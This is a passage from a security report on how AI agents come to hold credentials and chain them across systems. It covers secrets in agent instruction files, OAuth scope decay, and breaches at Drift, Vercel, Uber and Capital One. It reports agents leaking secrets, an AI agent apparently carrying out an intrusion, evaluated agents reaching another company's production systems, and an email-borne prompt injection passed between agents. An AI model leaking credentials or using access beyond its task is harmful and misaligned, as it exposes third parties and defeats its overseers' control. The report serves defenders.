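| Instructions for Gemini CLI (Radware) | 29,609 | 142 | 0.48% |
| AGENT.md instructions (Radware) | 14,289 | 99 | 0.69% |
| Instructions for Copilot (Radware) | 15,000 | 79 | 0.53% |
| Skills with a hardcoded credential (Chen and colleagues) | 17,022 | 107 | 0.63% |
| Claude Code settings in npm packages (Lakera) | 428 | 33 | 7.7% |

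The settings files stand out, but few packages contain one. Lakera checked about 46,500 packages, and only 30 exposed a credential in a settings file. Radware's pattern search flagged 24,441 files, but only about 400 real credentials remained after a language model and then people checked the results. Radware's counts include weak secrets, such as passwords for a test database. Of the keys that Radware could safely try, 60% worked. Both companies sell security products for AI systems.

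Other counts of exposed secrets don't show how common the problem is among users, because they have no denominator. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, 2,117 (8.8%) of which worked. The security company Apiiro searched GitHub for secrets saved by Claude Code, and two articles give different totals for what it found. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 repositories. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,122 in local settings files and 1,160 elsewhere, which add up to 2,282.

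Hardcoded keys were a minority of the credential problems Chen and colleagues found. They flagged 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, for exposing credentials. Of the problems caused by carelessness rather than malice, 73.5% involved debugging output. A script prints the user's key while it runs, and the agent's software then passes everything the script prints to the model. A scan for stored keys would miss this because the key isn't in the skill. Chen and colleagues note that skills can reach the user's keys because they run with ambient authority.

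It is unclear whether AI-written code leaks more secrets than human-written code. GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of commits written with Claude Code in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. Its monthly figures for Claude Code peak at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fall to 13 by December, about the same as for people. The yearly average of 3.2%, or 32 per 1,000, is higher than the worst month, so the two sets of figures must measure different things. Claude Code's commits were also about twice as long as people's for much of the year, so each had more code that could contain a secret.

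Radware found signs of AI authorship in only 10% to 16% of the commits that put a secret into an instruction file, and concluded that people had typed in most of the keys. Chen and colleagues found such signs in 72% of their hardcoded cases in skills, but AI probably writes a much larger share of skills than of instruction files.

### Agents that read whole configuration files

A credential in a file matters to an agent only if the agent reads it. Many projects keep their keys together in an environment file, usually named `.env`, so an agent that opens the file to check one setting also reads every key in it.

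Small tests suggest that coding agents readily expose secrets. Roleke planted realistic secrets in six projects and asked several agents to look around the code and help with setup. Every agent exposed at least one secret in every project on every run. In one project, agents exposed only one on average, perhaps because the secrets were spread over several files. The request encouraged the agents to open configuration files, so the result doesn't show how often they do so in other work. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes a similar test, in which a user asks to see everything configured in a project. The paper notes that the agent has no built-in distinction between files it should summarize and files it can reproduce.

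The press reported a case from actual work in November 2026. According to *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026), a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, then read all the computer's environment variables and exposed live passwords. According to the assistant's own output, it leaked production passwords and tokens for a personnel system after reading entire configuration files in ten sessions. The article's tags include a security product, NordLayer AI Scout, so a vendor may have supplied the case. A model's account of its own actions is also weak evidence, as it was at PocketOS. But the failure would not require unusual behaviour from the agent, because listing every variable is an ordinary way to look for a missing setting.

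Users can forbid some of this reading. The example settings in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation deny access to `.env` files and to a folder named `secrets`. Such rules depend on somebody remembering where the credentials are, and even careful people forget. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) used an isolated environment to test whether coding agents respect written limits, but mistakenly left API keys for four AI companies in every agent's environment.

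No study reports how often working credentials appear in code and configuration in ordinary work. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that no benchmark measures secret leakage under realistic conditions, and that repository scans miss secrets that appear only briefly in an agent's output.

### The chance of meeting a working credential

A simple calculation shows how exposure grows as an agent reads more code. Suppose a share $p$ of repositories holds a working secret. An agent that reads $n$ repositories, each chosen independently, meets at least one such secret with probability

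$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Marshall's GitLab scan suggests a $p$ of about 0.0031. This assumes each of the 17,430 secrets was in a different repository, so $p$ would be lower if some repositories held several.

Nobody has published the same figure for internal code, but GitGuardian's numbers allow a rough guess. If 32.2% of internal repositories hold a secret, and 12% of those secrets work, as on the exposed GitLab servers, then $p$ is about 0.039. The estimate combines two populations and assumes one secret per repository, so it is only an illustration.

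| Repositories read | Public code, $p = 0.0031$ | Internal code, $p = 0.039$ (a guess) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 4% |
| 10 | 3% | 33% |
| 100 | 27% | 98% |

An agent that works on one public project will probably never come across a working secret there, but one that searches all of a company's code very probably will if the guess is roughly right.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because repositories at one company share authors, templates and habits, and people copy the same key from one project to the next. Marshall's 17,430 secrets belonged to 2,804 internet domains, an average of six each. Suppose that a tenth of companies account for all the leaks, with $p = 0.031$, so that the average across all companies is still 0.0031. An agent that reads 100 repositories at one of these careless companies has a 96% chance of finding a working secret. Averaged over all companies,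 the probability is just under 10%, compared with 27% under independence. With clustering, the formula therefore overstates the risk for a typical agent and understates it for an agent at a careless company.

The calculation also assumes that the agent reads everything a scanner reads. Marshall's tool searched each repository's full history, whereas an agent may open only a few current files. But the calculation leaves out the environment variables, home folders and chat messages that an agent may also be able to read.

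### What each credential opens

These studies count secrets but rarely measure what each one gives access to, which determines how much it adds to an agent's reachable closure. One administrator's key can add more than a thousand keys for a weather service. GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of working secrets are inherently low-impact, for example because they belong to test systems. The rewards that companies paid Marshall for reporting leaks also suggest that the number of secrets is a poor guide to their importance. GitLab had nearly three times as many working secrets as Bitbucket, but the rewards came to about $9,000 for leaks on GitLab and $10,000 for leaks on Bitbucket. One Slack token earned $2,100.

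Dahlmanns and colleagues scanned the internet and found 275,269 computers that identify themselves with one of the leaked private keys. These computers relied on only 740 of the 52,107 keys. If API keys and tokens are distributed as unevenly, an average count per repository is a poor guide to the worst that an agent could reach.

Researchers could trace the private keys because computers on the internet publicly show which key they use. To learn what an API key or token permits, researchers would usually have to use it. The scanner Marshall used can list a key's permissions, but Marshall warns readers to run that feature only on their own secrets or with the owner's authorization.

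## Salesloft Drift: OAuth grants that carry access from one service to the next

OAuth tokens are easier to assess than API keys, because an application must name the scopes it wants before a user approves them. But a scope describes access to a single service, not what someone could reach with credentials that people have left in that service's data. In August 2025, an intruder who had stolen one chat agent's tokens used them to copy customer records from hundreds of companies, then searched those records for more credentials.

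### From consent screen to refresh token

Before OAuth, an application that worked with someone's email or photos had to store that person's password. As Hardt (2012) explains in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the application then had far more access than it needed, and the user could shut it out only by changing the password, which shut out every other application too. OAuth gives each application a credential of its own. Suppose a user wants an AI assistant to summarize the invoices that arrive in a Gmail account:

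1. The assistant's software sends the user's browser to Google's authorization server, which issues tokens, with a list of the scopes it wants.
2. The server checks who the user is and shows a consent screen listing those scopes.
3. If the user approves, the server sends the browser back to the assistant's software with a code.
4. The software sends the code to the server, proves its own identity and receives an access token. The server may add a refresh token.
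5. The software includes the access token in each request to Gmail, which checks that the token is valid and covers the request.
6. When the access token expires, the software uses the refresh token to get a new one, with the same scope or a narrower one.

After step 3, the user can close the browser and the assistant can still read mail overnight. Step 6 can repeat until the refresh token expires or someone revokes it. Access continues after the assistant has summarized the invoices because the token doesn't record what the task was. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls this kind of problem authorization decay, in which authority that was appropriate at one point in a task later becomes excessive or out of date.

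Because the application works without the user, it has to store the refresh token. A thief who copies the token can get lasting access within its scope, but may also need the credential the application uses to prove its identity.

### Scopes wider than the task

Google publishes the full list of Gmail scopes and advises developers to choose the narrowest one that will do. For an agent that works unattended, even the narrowest suitable scope usually covers much more than the task:

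| Task | Narrowest suitable scope | What else it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize this month's invoices | `gmail.readonly` | Reading every other message, and the account's settings |
| Email a weekly report to one manager | `gmail.send` | Sending any message to anyone |
| File messages under labels | `gmail.modify` | Reading all mail, and writing and sending messages |
| Permanently delete old newsletters | `mail.google.com` | Reading, sending and permanently deleting all mail |

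None of Google's scopes limits an application to one sender, one label or one month. A few apply only while the user is running an add-on inside Gmail, so they don't suit an agent that works alone. Google tells developers to request the full-mailbox scope only if their application must delete mail without moving it to the trash first.

Google Drive has a better option, the `drive.file` scope, which covers files that the application created or that the user opened with it. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers to use it if their applications handle only specific files. But this works only if someone can choose the files beforehand. An agent that has to find the files relevant to a question needs to search the whole drive. Google's *Restricted Scopes* puts full and read-only access to Drive in the same category as full and read-only access to Gmail, and developers who keep such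 data on their servers must pass a security assessment.

The *Authorization Architectures* review explains that a scope like `files.read` doesn't specify which documents the task concerns, who may receive their contents, how many requests the agent may make, or that access should end with the task. A better-designed list of scopes could add some of these limits. The task's purpose is harder to add because the user gave it to the agent as a sentence, and Gmail can't check requests against that sentence.

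### How the intruder reached the customers' records

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites so visitors can contact them. Many customers of its owner, Salesloft, had connected Drift to Salesforce, where companies keep records about their own customers. These connections used OAuth tokens, which an intruder found in Drift's environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider.

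Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* describes the first part of the chain, based on an investigation by the security firm Mandiant. Between March and June 2025, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code from several repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The intruder also used GitHub access tokens to look for secrets, and stole some that Salesloft kept in environment variables. The intruder then entered Drift's AWS environment and took customers' OAuth tokens.

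Salesloft has not published which credential gave the intruder access to AWS. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that the company had not explained how the intruder got into GitHub or AWS, or why the tokens were stored there. Salesloft later said it had replaced secrets found in its code. The intruder could therefore plausibly have used a key from a GitHub repository to get into AWS, but the company has not confirmed this.

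In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google's threat intelligence group and Google-owned Mandiant report that the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce systems from 8 to 18 August. The data included user lists, accounts, sales opportunities and support cases. The intruder then searched it for AWS access keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a service that stores company databases. Larsen and colleagues judge that collecting credentials was the main aim. Google's group told The Hacker News, for *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025), that the theft might have affected more than 700 organizations.

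One of them was Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the intruder first logged in to its Salesforce system on 12 August. After several days of exploring, the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases on 17 August in just over three minutes. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers for credentials in support requests, but some had pasted them in. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 API tokens for its own services. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

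The chain, as far as the companies have described it, looks like this:

| Hop | Access in hand | What it opened | Credentials found there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Salesloft's GitHub account | Code and environment variables | Secrets, which Salesloft has not identified |
| 1 | Access to Drift's AWS environment | Drift's stored data | Customers' OAuth tokens |
| 2 | Customers' OAuth tokens | Salesforce records and a few mailboxes | AWS keys, passwords, Snowflake and Cloudflare tokens |
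| 3 | Keys found in the records | Cloud accounts and databases of the customers, and of their own customers | Unknown |

The intruder did try the third hop. On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce system, the intruder tested a token that Cloudflare had issued to one of its customers, but the token was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where the token came from, but suggests it might have been in data stolen from another Drift customer.

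Salesloft first told customers that the incident affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace (employer-managed) accounts. Elastic, a software company, found that its Salesforce system was untouched but that one of its mailboxes was exposed in this way. A company that had checked only its Salesforce logs would have missed the access to its email.

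Neither Google nor Salesloft reports that Drift's language model took part or could read the stored tokens. The breach therefore shows what the service running the agent could reach, which may be more than the agent itself could. Someone who classified Drift by its visible function would still have underestimated its access. Drift lets website visitors contact a company, which hardly requires exporting every support case, but the stolen tokens allowed such exports.

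Other thefts followed the same pattern. In November 2025, intruders reached Salesforce data through Gainsight, another company whose software connects to Salesforce. Google's researchers believed the breach might have affected more than 200 Salesforce systems, according to TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies*. TechNadu's *Salesforce Data Stolen via Third-Party Gainsight, ShinyHunters Claim Breach* reports that the hackers claimed to have reached 285 systems using secrets stolen through Drift. If that is true, the Drift theft also gave them the access Gainsight held to its customers' systems, but extortionists have reason to exaggerate. A *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, describes a June 2026 breach at Klue, which sells companies information about their competitors. One credential for a service account let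 the intruder steal customers' OAuth tokens for Salesforce, Slack, Google Drive and other services.

### Vercel: one employee's approval

Drift's customers had chosen it as a supplier, but Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, had not chosen Context AI. Context AI was a small company whose office software let AI agents act in a user's other applications. According to its *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up for the software with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

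In March 2026, Context AI found an intruder in its AWS environment and shut down both the environment and the product. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. Shutting down the product had not revoked those tokens, because Google controls whether they still work.

Vercel (2026) confirms the rest of the chain in its bulletin. The intruder used the access gained at Context AI to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and used that to reach the employee's Vercel account. From there, the intruder moved into Vercel's internal systems and decrypted some customers' environment variables. Customers had not marked these variables as "sensitive", a setting that prevents anyone from reading a value back later, but they could still include API keys and database passwords. Vercel warned customers that deleting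 their projects was not enough, because the stolen secrets might still give access to their live systems.

Neither company explains how a token gave control of the whole Google account, or how that account gave access to the Vercel one. A mailbox can be used to reset passwords elsewhere, but neither company says that this happened. Context AI points out that Vercel's settings apparently let an employee grant such broad access to a company account, while Vercel's bulletin doesn't mention the "Allow All" grant. Context AI has an interest in sharing the blame, but if it is right, a Vercel administrator could have blocked the grant before any theft.

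### How a chain loses the first request's limits

In both breaches, the service that released the data received a valid credential but had no record of what the user wanted done. The same thing can happen without theft whenever one agent or service passes work to another.

*Authorization Architectures* describes a user who asks an agent to summarize invoices from an inbox. One of the emails contains text requesting a payment, and the agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user allowed only reading. The finance agent has its own valid credential for making payments, so the payment service accepts the request. The service can verify the caller's identity but has no way to check whether the instruction came from the user or from an email.

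The loss can be written in terms of sets. Let $L_1$ be the actions that the user meant to allow, and let $L_2, \dots, L_n$ be the actions permitted by each credential along the chain. If every limit travelled with the request, the last service would carry out an action $a$ only if

$$a \in L_1 \cap L_2 \cap \dots \cap L_n$$

The last service often checks only that $a \in L_n$. In the invoice example, $L_1$ allows reading invoices and $L_n$ allows making payments, so the payment passes this check even though it would have failed the combined one.

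Services work this way largely because they were built for lasting identities. Bucci and colleagues point out that agents may exist for only seconds, so it is impractical to add each one to a service's access list. An MCP server, which connects agents to such services, is therefore likely to act under a longer-lived identity, such as the user's. They call this impersonation and compare it to giving a friend your personal code for a nightclub. The club can't tell which of you came in, and you can't shut out the friend without changing the code. In true delegation, the friend would have a separate permission that you could revoke without changing your own code, and its use could be traced to the friend.

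By this test, OAuth's first step is real delegation, because Drift's token is separate from the user's password and can be revoked separately. The problem arises if Drift or an agent then passes work to another service, which receives only Drift's token or a standing account. The *Authorization Architectures* review finds the same weakness in the large cloud companies' agent platforms. These platforms can restrict the kinds of tools an agent may call, but the final service receives the agent's identity without the limits the user set.

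Extensions to OAuth deal with part of this problem. One adds structured details about a particular transaction, and another lets a service exchange a token for one that shows on whose behalf the service is acting. Researchers have also proposed tokens that each holder can narrow before passing them on. The review considers these proposals to be at an early stage and finds no agreed way to turn a request in ordinary language into limits that a machine can enforce.

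The combined check is also difficult because the services don't share a vocabulary. A payment service can't test an action against "read invoices" unless someone has translated that limit into terms the service uses. Bucci and colleagues argue that a company can hardly be expected to understand the policies of firms it doesn't deal with directly, and compare this to requiring a programmer to know the inputs of every function that will run further down the chain. An administrator could define common terms within one company, but Drift, Salesforce and several hundred customers would need a shared standard.

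Even a perfect standard might not have stopped the Drift thefts. If Salesforce had required each request to include evidence of the website visitor's inquiry that prompted it, an intruder who controlled Drift's systems might have forged that evidence, unless it came from outside Drift. A cruder limit, accepting Drift's token only from known network addresses, could have helped more. Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known list of addresses, and the intruder's requests came from others. With that limit, Salesforce would have refused them, at least until the intruder found a way to send requests from inside Drift's network.

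### What a consent screen can show

A supplier might answer that users agreed to this access, because the consent screen named the application and the scopes, and a user approved them. Context AI comes close to this defence in its statement that the employee chose "Allow All".

Consent did set some limits. Larsen and colleagues report that the stolen email tokens gave access only to accounts specifically connected to Drift, not to others at the same company. Because the access came through OAuth, Salesloft and Salesforce could also cancel every token at once on 20 August, without asking anyone to change a password. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to replace those keys themselves.

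But the people who consented were often not the people harmed. Consent can justify a risk to the person who accepts it, but not to third parties whose keys happen to be in the data. Whoever connected Drift to Cloudflare's Salesforce system could agree on Cloudflare's behalf. The customers who had pasted tokens into support requests never saw a consent screen, and may not have known that Cloudflare used Drift. Vercel's customers likewise had no say in one employee's choice of office software.

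A person who connects a printing service to a photo collection, as in Hardt's example, can predict fairly well what the service will do. An agent is harder to predict because it chooses its requests only after the user has approved the scopes. The review notes that the user may also approve access to a calendar, a mailbox and a contact list on separate screens, none of which shows what an agent could infer by combining the data.

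Even a careful reader of Salesforce's approval screen would learn little about systems two hops away. In the Drift case, Salesloft could have known where it kept its tokens and who could get to them. A Salesforce customer could have found the credentials in its own records by searching for them, as Cloudflare did after the theft. Only the issuers of those credentials knew what each one gave access to. To show all of this on the screen, Salesforce would have had to collect it from hundreds of organizations.

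Software could give a more modest warning by scanning the data that the scope covers before a company connects an application, and reporting how many strings in it look like working keys. An administrator could then remove them or refuse the connection. But the count would be accurate only on the day of the scan, because a customer might paste a new token into a support case the next day.

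## Intrusions in which one credential led to many systems

The Drift thefts spread because hundreds of companies had connected to the same supplier, but one credential can also lead to another within a single organization. In September 2022, an intruder at Uber, the ride-hailing company, claimed that a password in a script had given access to the company's password vault, and that the vault had given access to many other systems. In May 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig described an intruder's AI agent that used a series of credentials to get from a notebook server to a database. The single change that would have cut off most of the access depends on how each hop worked.

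### Stored secrets and access rules

A hop requires a place that contains a credential, and a rule that lets the holder of an earlier credential read that place. Credential $x$ yields credential $y$ if, for some place $p$,

$$x \text{ may read } p \quad\text{and}\quad p \text{ contains } y$$

A defender can break either condition. Deleting $y$ from $p$ removes the hop for everyone who can read $p$, but leaves any other credentials in $p$ exposed. Revoking $x$'s right to read $p$ protects every credential in $p$, but only from holders of $x$.

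In a stored-secret link, somebody left a credential in a place meant for something else, such as a script or a settings file. In a policy link, somebody wrote an access rule to let the holder of one credential read another in a proper credential store, or use a system directly. Administrators can find policy links by reading the access rules, but they have to search the files to find stored-secret links.

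### Uber, September 2022

According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the intrusion began with a contractor's account. Uber thinks the intruder probably bought the password on the dark web after malware stole it from the contractor's own device. Each login also needed the contractor's approval, and the intruder kept trying to log in until the contractor approved one. The intruder then got into several other employees' accounts, which gave the intruder elevated permissions on tools including Slack and G Suite, Google's office software.

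Uber doesn't explain how one account led to the others, but the intruder did in a message that Help Net Security's *Uber hacked, attacker tears through the company's systems* (2022) reproduces. According to the message, a shared network folder held scripts for administrative work, and one of them contained an administrator's password for Thycotic, a vault for a company's most powerful credentials. The intruder claimed to have extracted "secrets for all services" from the vault, including those for AWS, G Suite, Duo (which approves logins), OneLogin (which signs employees in to many services at once) and "DA", presumably the domain administrator account that controls a Windows network. The Stack also reported this story as the intruder's claim.

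| Hop | Access in hand | What it opened | Kind of link | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Contractor's password and an approved login | The contractor's account | Policy | Uber confirms the login |
| 1 | Access to the internal network | The vault administrator's password, in a script | Stored secret | Intruder's claim |
| 2 | Vault administrator's password | Credentials for many services | Policy | Intruder's claim |
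| Use | Credentials for those services | G Suite, Slack and other tools | Policy | Uber confirms the access, but doesn't mention the vault |

The two accounts are compatible, since the vault could have held the passwords to the other employees' accounts. Uber also replaced the keys to many internal services. It would have needed to do this if the attacker had opened the vault, but companies often do it as a precaution after a break-in.

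GitGuardian calls the hardcoded password in the script the critical vulnerability, which is right if the intruder's story is true. Without that password, the intruder could still have used the contractor's account and read the scripts, but could not have opened the vault. If the intruder reached the other employees' accounts by another route, removing the password would have protected much less.

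The script presumably needed some credential, but Uber could have given it an account that could fetch only the secrets it used, an example of attenuation. Or Uber could have changed the policy link, for example by requiring a second person's approval before an administrator could read the most powerful credentials. Requiring approval would also have helped if other scripts contained the same password.

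The number of hops is a poor measure of how much an intruder can reach. This chain had only two, but the second led to a vault built to hold the company's most powerful credentials. If the intruder also gained control of OneLogin or Duo, they might have reached services whose passwords weren't in the vault, because those two systems help control who can log in elsewhere.

The extent of the intruder's access is also disputed. SiliconANGLE (2022) describes screenshots that appear to show Uber's security software, AWS console, virtual machines and email administration. It quotes Sam Curry, a security engineer who had corresponded with the intruder: "They pretty much have full access to Uber". TechHQ's *'Awful' and 'Weak' security* describes screenshots that showed access to cloud servers where Uber kept source code, financial data and customer data.

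Four days after announcing the incident, Uber said it had not seen any access to the systems that run its apps, to user accounts, or to the databases that hold card numbers and trip histories. It had found no changes to its code and no access to customer data at its cloud providers. The intruder had downloaded some Slack messages and had accessed or downloaded information from an invoice management tool. The intruder could also open Uber's dashboard at HackerOne, where researchers report security flaws, but Uber had already fixed the flaws in the reports the intruder could access.

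Curry was describing what the intruder could reach, while Uber was describing what the intruder had used. These can differ, because an intruder can hold a credential that gives access to customer records without opening them. The intruder had reason to exaggerate, and Uber had reason to play down the damage while its investigation was unfinished. The evidence for broad access is good, because Uber confirmed part of it and the screenshots suggest more, but the only evidence for the route through the vault is the intruder's own account.

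### The notebook server, May 2026

Sysdig's researchers recorded the other intrusion on 10 May 2026, and Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, sets out its timeline. It began on an internet-facing server that ran marimo, a notebook program in which people write and run Python code. A flaw in marimo gave the intruder a shell there. From then on, the chain depended on credentials:

| Hop | Access in hand | What it opened | Kind of link |
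|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The notebook program's user account | Two AWS credentials on the server | Stored secret |
| 2 | AWS credentials | An SSH key, in AWS Secrets Manager | Policy |
| 3 | SSH key | A database password, in a file on the bastion server | Stored secret |
| Use | Database password | The contents of an internal database | Policy |

Secrets Manager is Amazon's service for storing credentials. An SSH key lets its holder log in to another computer, here a bastion, the guarded entrance to an internal network. Clark's count of four "pivots" includes the move into the database.

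Clark's timeline runs for nearly 69 minutes, although Clark says the whole chain took under an hour and Alger (2026), in *AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own*, repeats that figure. Most of the time was a wait between the search for credentials, which began 30 seconds after the first connection, and the first request to AWS, which came 62 minutes later. Everything after that request took less than six minutes, which would have left a person little time to step in. If the AWS credentials had expired after half an hour, they would have been useless by the time the intruder tried them.

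Alger writes that AI drove the entire attack, while Clark attributes only the part after the break-in to an agent. The best evidence of an agent comes from the last two minutes, on the bastion. One group of commands began with a note in Chinese that meant "See what else we can do", and a password from one command's output appeared in later commands. Clark also argues that the agent guessed the names of the database tables it copied. This evidence is weaker, because the agent had requested a list of tables eight seconds earlier and could have taken the names from the reply.

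The best link in the attack chain to remove was the permission that let the notebook's AWS credentials read the SSH key. Clark's advice in May was mainly to update marimo, replace exposed credentials and monitor more closely. *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by September Sysdig was also advising companies to limit permissions so that a notebook's credentials cannot read a bastion's key.

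Deleting the AWS credentials from the server would have broken the chain one step earlier, but a notebook may need such credentials to fetch data, while it has little need to log in to a bastion. Removing the rule for both credentials would have closed this route to the bastion and the database, although the intruder could still have used any other AWS access the credentials gave. A search for hardcoded secrets would not have found this link, because the SSH key was in a store designed for such keys.

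As at PocketOS, the access didn't depend on AI. In September, Sysdig described a person who took the same route to a bastion without it. The Hacker News' *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (2026) gives the time for the final run, but Mascellino reports that the person had first spent about four hours writing and correcting the scripts. A company's own agent running in such a notebook under the same account could reach the same systems.

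In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had developed and was evaluating reached production systems at another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They did so partly with credentials they had found, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

### A chain that researchers may have built

Clark doesn't say who owned the notebook server, which may have been a Sysdig decoy. In April, Sysdig had watched intruders on a decoy marimo notebook stocked with realistic fake credentials. Mascellino reports that Sysdig also planted an instruction in the vulnerable container it was watching, meant to make AI agents reveal themselves by repeating a hidden marker. Every AI-driven operator that Sysdig had profiled on this flaw repeated the marker, presumably including the one in May.

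These signs aren't conclusive, since Sysdig also sells software that monitors customers' servers. *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026* (Morin, 2026) describes the May intrusion as seen "in the wild", but that could refer to a real intruder even if the server was a decoy.

If the target was a decoy, Sysdig decided where to put each credential and what it would give access to. The intrusion would still be good evidence that an agent can follow a chain of three hops, but not that any company had left such a chain in its own systems. In the Uber case, the company and its systems were real, but the evidence for the middle of the chain depends on the intruder's account.

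### Why short chains are missing from the evidence

The Uber and Salesloft Drift intrusions and the 2019 theft from the bank Capital One are a poor sample of what happens after someone finds a credential. Companies rarely announce that an intruder found one key and could not get any further. Journalists, regulators and security vendors pay attention when an intruder reaches customer data or dozens of systems.

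The effect can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of intrusions lead to a long chain and the rest stop after one hop. Suppose also that 60% of the long chains become public, but only 2% of the short ones. The share of long chains among published cases is then

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.60}{0.10 \times 0.60 + 0.90 \times 0.02} \approx 0.77$$

A reader of breach reports would find long chains in about three-quarters of the cases, although they made up a tenth of all intrusions.

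Some long chains also stay hidden. Uber's intruder posted a message to the whole company on Slack and shared screenshots with outsiders. An intruder who reached the same systems but kept quiet might never have made the news. Published cases therefore can't reliably show how often long chains occur, but the Drift thefts, which several companies investigated, show that they do occur outside researchers' decoys.

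Morin writes that companies often store credentials for model providers, cloud accounts and databases together in the software they use to build AI applications. If so, agents that run in that software may be able to reach an unusually large number of systems. But Morin draws on intrusions that Sysdig chose to publish, and doesn't say how often servers running this software hold working credentials for other systems.

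The April decoy recorded intrusions that stopped before reaching another system, which are rarely seen. *CVE-2026-39987 update* (Clark, 2026) lists 12 sources of intrusions over four days. Only two used credentials from the notebook to enter another system, one a PostgreSQL database and the other Redis, a data store. Others looked around, tested the flaw or tried to install malware. At least two collected credentials without using them during those four days, perhaps intending to sell them or come back later.

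Two in twelve can't be used to estimate how often real chains continue, because the sample is tiny, the credentials were fake, and intruders who want to install malware may have no interest in a database. An agent with a task to finish might also behave differently from these intruders. To find out how common long chains are, researchers would have to choose agents regardless of whether anything had gone wrong and trace what each agent's credentials open.

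Breach reports also usually describe the route an intruder took and omit routes that nobody tried. Cutting one link at Uber or on the notebook server would have stopped the reported chain, but another script or rule might have led to the same systems. A defender needs a map of all the links to be sure that a cut removes those systems from an agent's closure.

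## Capital One and agent sandboxes: credentials that the cloud hands to running code

Somebody had left the AWS credentials on Sysdig's notebook server, and a defender could have deleted them. But cloud providers also supply credentials to running programs on request, so an agent that runs code on a cloud machine can often obtain a working credential even if nobody has saved one on the disk.

### The metadata endpoint

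A program on a rented cloud machine often needs the provider's other services, such as file storage. The customer attaches a role to the machine, and the program gets temporary keys for that role from the instance metadata endpoint, a small web service at the local address 169.254.169.254. The endpoint also supplies ordinary facts about the machine, such as its region. Only software on the machine can reach that address directly. According to the security training company SANS, machines on Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle Cloud typically have an endpoint at the same address.

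The original version of Amazon's endpoint doesn't authenticate the programs that call it. PacketMischief's *Amazon EC2 Credential Exfiltration* (2023) quotes Amazon's warning that the data "is not protected by authentication or cryptographic methods" and that potentially any software on the machine can view it. A program gets the keys by sending a request to the endpoint's address, and the request succeeds because the program is running on that machine.

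This is ambient authority in the strict sense. It also fits the part of Miller's definition about authority that a user exercises without selecting it. AWS's programming libraries automatically try the endpoint if they find no other credential, so a program may use the role even though its author never mentioned one. Someone can also copy the keys and use them away from the machine, as PacketMischief explains.

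The endpoint is still safer than what it replaced. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that customers no longer had to write keys into programs or distribute them by hand. A key in a file can work for years, as GitGuardian's repeated checks found, whereas a role's keys expire within hours and never need to enter a repository. The owner can also reduce the role's permissions without changing the program. But code that stays on the machine can keep requesting new keys, so the expiry mainly limits someone who has copied a key and no longer has access to the machine.

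### Service-account tokens in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across a group of machines, also gives credentials to running code. It runs containers in units called pods, and each pod has a service account, which is an identity for programs. By default, Kubernetes places a token for that account in a file inside the pod's containers. A program can use the token to send requests to the Kubernetes control service, which starts, stops and configures pods.

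An administrator can turn this off by setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false` on the service account or on a single pod. If the two settings conflict, the pod's setting applies. Many programs never contact the control service, so they don't need the token.

The token often permits very little, because when Kubernetes' role-based access control is on, the default service account can do little more than look up which kinds of request exist. But if someone gives that account more permissions to make one program work, every pod in the same namespace (a subdivision of the system) that doesn't specify another account gets them too.

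Removing the Kubernetes token also doesn't block access to the cloud provider's metadata endpoint. Aqua Security's *KHV053* warns that code in a pod may be able to query the AWS metadata endpoint of the machine running the pod. An agent in a pod without a Kubernetes token might still obtain credentials for that machine's role, which could give it access to storage and databases unrelated to Kubernetes.

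### Capital One, 2019

In March 2019, an intruder copied records from the bank Capital One about roughly 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. FBI agent Martini (2019) writes in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* that a misconfigured firewall let outsiders run commands on a server. One command obtained the credentials of a role whose name ended in "WAF-Role". WAF stands for web application firewall, a program that filters requests to a website.

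The intruder used those credentials to list more than 700 storage buckets and copy data from the ones the role could read. Martini doesn't say how many those were, so the role may have been able to open fewer buckets than it could list. The complaint doesn't name the cloud provider, which was AWS. It also doesn't mention the metadata endpoint, but that is where a server gets its role's credentials.

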